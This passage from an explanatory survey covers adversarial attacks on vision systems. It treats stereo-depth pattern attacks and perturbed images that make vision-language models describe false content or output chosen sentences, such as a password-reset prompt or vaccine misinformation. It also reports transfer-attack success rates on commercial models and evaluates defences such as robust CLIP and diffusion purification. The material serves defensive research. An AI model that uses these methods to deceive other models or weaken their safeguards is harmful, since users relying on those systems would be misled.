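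A second 2026 attack changes a system's estimate of distance rather than its labels. A stereo camera finds the distance to a point by matching it between two side-by-side images and measuring how far it shifts. Regular stripes or checks offer several similar matches, and a wrong match gives a wrong distance. In *Illusion of Depth*, Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) used such patterns against a commercial stereo camera. The largest errors made obstacles appear 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer than they were.

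The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle to create false depths. In a driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving system. Ordinary objects such as striped fences can cause the same error. The attack requires no adversarial machine learning, and a classifier could label the vehicle correctly throughout. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found existing defences ineffective and propose adding a check to the matching step that uses similarity scores to detect and suppress false depths.

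## Perturbed images given to vision-language models

A vision-language model, such as GPT-6 or Claude, answers questions about a picture in sentences instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Its first stage is usually a neural network that processes pixels, and small perturbations can fool that network much as they fool a classifier. When this happens, the rest of the model describes something that is not in the picture.

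### From pixels to sentences

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, describe a typical model as three networks in a row. An image encoder f turns the image I into vectors (lists of numbers), roughly one for each small patch of the picture. A projector M converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model L then writes the answer y from those vectors and the user's question T:

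$$y = L\big(M(f(I)),\,T\big)$$

Many models use CLIP as their encoder. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions, so that a picture and its caption get vectors pointing in nearly the same direction. CLIP can also label images by itself. It compares the image's vector φ(x) with the vector ψ(t_k) of a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" for each class k, and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

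$$\arg\max_k \; \cos\big(\varphi(x),\,\psi(t_k)\big)$$

Suppose each vector has only two numbers, with "dog" at (1, 0), "cat" at (0, 1) and a picture of a dog at (0.8, 0.6). The picture's similarity is 0.8 to "dog" and 0.6 to "cat". A perturbation that changes the picture's vector to (0.6, 0.8) swaps the two similarities, so CLIP classifies the picture as "cat".

In an open model such as LLaVA or OpenFlamingo, the language model receives vectors from the CLIP image encoder but not the pixels, so it cannot check the vectors against the image. If the vectors resemble those of a cat, it will describe a cat. An attacker can therefore target the encoder alone, which takes much less computation than attacking the whole model. Researchers have also used perturbed images to weaken the safeguards that stop such models from producing harmful text.

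### White-box attacks on open models

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) attacked OpenFlamingo with full access to its parameters. They scored its captions with CIDEr, which measures how many phrases a caption shares with human-written captions. Good captions can score above 100, and captions randomly assigned to the wrong pictures score about 3.

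OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on unaltered photographs. Its score fell to 9.6 when the perturbations had an L∞ budget of 1/255, one step on the 0-to-255 scale, and to 1.7 when the budget was 4/255. It described a perturbed image of horses grazing in a field as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. Its accuracy on a set of questions about pictures fell from 34.7% to 1.9% at 1/255.

Schlarmann and Hein also tried to make the model output an exact sentence. "Please reset your password" appeared in 52% of captions at 1/255 and in all of them at 4/255. A longer false sentence about vaccination appeared in 4% of captions at 1/255 and 84% at 4/255. These attacks took 500 gradient steps. In a separate test at 1/255, the success rate was 12% after 100 steps and 83% after 5,000, so stopping at 100 steps would have made the model look fairly resistant.

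### Making CLIP robust

If the weakness is in the encoder, a defender can replace the encoder and leave the rest of the model alone. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, did this with a form of adversarial training called FARE. It adjusts the encoder φ so that every perturbed version z of an image x gets nearly the same vector as the original encoder gave the clean image:

$$\min_\varphi \sum_x \; \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \big\|\varphi(z)-\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

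The unperturbed image is one of the permitted versions, so the new encoder also gives it a vector close to the one from the original encoder. The language model can therefore use the new encoder without retraining. FARE needs no labels, and it took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

The table shows results for FARE trained and attacked at 4/255. The first three rows are for LLaVA, and the others are for CLIP used as a classifier. Caption results are CIDEr scores, and the rest are accuracies in per cent.

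| Test | Clean, original CLIP | Clean, robust CLIP | Attacked, original CLIP | Attacked, robust CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (COCO) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 3.1 | 40.9 |
| Questions about pictures (VQAv2) | 74.5 | 68.3 | 0.0 | 30.5 |
| Questions about text in pictures (TextVQA) | 37.1 | 27.6 | 0.0 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet labels | 74.9 | 70.4 | 0.0 | 33.3 |
| Labels in 13 other collections | 73.1 | 61.1 | 0.0 | 32.4 |

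An earlier method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to label perturbed ImageNet images correctly. It did better than FARE on ImageNet, but because it fitted the encoder to one list of classes, it did worse on clean images from the other 13 datasets, where its accuracy averaged 54.2%.

Schlarmann and colleagues also tried to make LLaVA output six chosen sentences, using 25 images per sentence and 10,000 steps per attack. All 150 attempts succeeded when LLaVA used the original CLIP, and none succeeded with the robust version. This is a lenient test of the defence, since an attack counted only if the exact sentence appeared. The caption score of 40.9 shows that an attacker who accepts any wrong description can still do a lot of damage.

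Later work uses other sources of guidance. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) used written descriptions to guide training. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) found that ALIGN, a different image-text model, can recognise adversarial images made for CLIP, and used ALIGN to give CLIP some robustness.

### Transfer to commercial models

Attackers cannot compute gradients for a commercial model, so they compute a perturbation on public encoders and rely on it transferring to the commercial model. Szegedy and colleagues first observed such transfer in 2013. Transfer is harder when encoders depend on different parts of a picture. Zhang and colleagues compared the most important fifth of the patches for CLIP with the most important fifth for another encoder, SigLIP, and found that only about 16% of the patches in either set were in both.

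*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes M-Attack, which overcomes much of this difficulty. The attacker chooses a target picture and perturbs the original until three CLIP encoders give the two pictures similar vectors. Each step uses a random crop, enlarged to full size, so that the attack doesn't depend on any single position or scale. Most attacks failed without the cropping.

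One test used 100 pairs of pictures at a perturbation size of 16/255. Each commercial model described both the altered picture and the target, and an attack succeeded if a judging model scored the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. The success rate was 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The descriptions often matched the target only partly. On GPT-4o, 13% contained every keyword that people had assigned to the target.

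In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) improved the attack by averaging gradients over ten crops at each step and adding pictures similar to the target. They tested it on newer models with the same threshold of 0.3. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 16/255, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
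| GPT-6 Astra | 13 | 44 | 60 | 53 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 51 | 61 | 52 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19 | 49 | 76 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | – | – | 97 | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 57 | 98 | 98 | 97 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 | 69 | 95 | 88 |

The first three columns come from 100 pairs and are less reliable than the last. A second run on GPT-6 Luna at 16/255, apparently with the same settings, gave 58% instead of 76%. The judging model seems to rarely count failed attacks as successes, because an older, nearly useless attack scored at most 5% on any of the six models.

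A perturbation budget of 16/255 is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10 and four times that for ImageNet, and people can sometimes see the changes. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to look for altered pictures, the participants identified 42% of those at 16/255 and 27% of those at 8/255.

It is easier to make a model give any wrong description of an image than a specific one chosen by the attacker. Zhang and colleagues' untargeted attack concentrates the perturbation on the parts of the image that a caption mentions. A language model judged the resulting descriptions, and the attack's success rate was 80% on GPT-4o, 67% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 82% on GPT-5.4. They give the perturbation budget as 8/255, but their formula sets only the average limit across pixels to that value, so pixels in the parts the caption mentions may change by more.

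None of these studies tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4, so the success rates for the newest models are unknown.

### Are more capable models harder to fool?

Newer models have not become steadily more robust. The original M-Attack succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o, 98% with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and 40% with GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate with Claude rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judging model changed between the older and newer tests, so small differences are meaningless, but that change is unlikely to explain such large shifts in opposite directions.

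GPT-5 was no harder to fool than GPT-4o, so the improvement in GPT-6 seems to come more from a specific change than from growing capability. GPT-6's encoder may simply be less like CLIP. When Zhao and colleagues added two non-CLIP models to the CLIP encoders they attacked, the success rate on the three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 percentage points, so part of the apparent robustness came from the attackers' choice of encoders.

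Extended reasoning has done little to protect models from these attacks so far. Li and colleagues' attack succeeded 94% of the time on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 were about equally vulnerable with and without extended reasoning. The researchers suggest that this is because the models reason only in text, after the encoder has produced the misleading vectors. The improved attack succeeded on GPT-5 100% of the time at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high.

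The attack succeeded on 98% of pictures against OpenAI's o3, even though o3 can go back to the image and zoom in on parts of it. In some cases o3 described an area as odd and examined it more closely, but its final answer stayed close to the target picture. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort, so it is unknown whether longer reasoning protects them.

### Compression and purification in front of the model

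Zhao and colleagues put two filters in front of older commercial models: JPEG compression at quality 75, and the diffusion purifier DiffPure at a weaker and a stronger setting. They do not describe adapting the attack to the filters, so these are static tests. The table gives the improved attack's success rate in per cent.

| Filter | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 67 | 97 |
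| JPEG | 97 | 68 | 82 |
| DiffPure, 25 steps | 72 | 20 | 56 |
| DiffPure, 75 steps | 7 | 6 | 8 |

JPEG compression had almost no effect on the attack against two of the three models, even though the attacker had not planned for it. A perturbation that must work on several encoders and at many scales apparently has to be coarse enough to survive compression. Resizing should help even less, because the attack already enlarges random crops at every step.

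The stronger DiffPure setting stopped nearly all the attacks, but an attack counted as successful only if the model described the target picture. A filter that ruined the image would do equally well on this measure. Zhao and colleagues compare the stronger setting to regenerating the image.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, measured how much purification reduces ordinary performance. Their purifier, DiffCAP, adds noise gradually until the encoder's vector changes little between steps, then removes the noise with a diffusion model. Most images need less noise than DiffPure adds, so DiffCAP takes about 1.1 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure. The table gives results for LLaVA. The attacks had a budget of 4/255 and were designed without taking the filter into account.

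| Filter | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Text questions, clean | Text questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Learned JPEG layer | 113.3 | 77.2 | 34.6% | 21.1% |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 20.9% | 22.2% |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 28.3% | 28.9% |

Purification does little harm to photo captions, but DiffPure cut LLaVA's accuracy by more than two-fifths on questions about text in a picture. Reading text depends on fine detail, which a diffusion model smooths over or redraws. DiffCAP seems to improve captions of clean images, but in another test by the same team it lowered their score slightly, from 125.9 to 122.2.

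A fourth filter, CLIPure, cleans CLIP's summary vector for the whole image instead of the pixels. With CLIPure, LLaVA's caption score under attack was only 3.4. Fu and colleagues suggest the score was low because captions depend mainly on the patch vectors, which CLIPure does not repair.

Fu and colleagues also compare these scores with FARE's 40.9 and conclude that purification is far better. The comparison is unfair because FARE's score comes from an attack on the robust encoder, while the purifiers' scores come from attacks on the bare model. Schlarmann and colleagues had also tested FARE against static attacks, and LLaVA scored 105.3 with FARE, or 115.5 with a version of FARE trained at 2/255. The latter is almost the same as DiffCAP's 116.9, and FARE requires no extra work per image.

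Fu and colleagues tested DiffCAP against attackers who knew about it, using BPDA, with and without EOT, at 8/255. LLaVA's caption score stayed at about 115. But these attacks were weaker than the ordinary attack even on the unprotected model, lowering its score to about 20 rather than 11.3. BPDA had also made an earlier diffusion purifier, GDMP, look far more robust than it was. The score of 115 therefore probably overstates DiffCAP's robustness.

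Adaptive attacks have already defeated simpler filters applied to images before they reach vision-language models. For example, the 2026 backdoor attack defeated JPEG compression, blurring and colour reduction.
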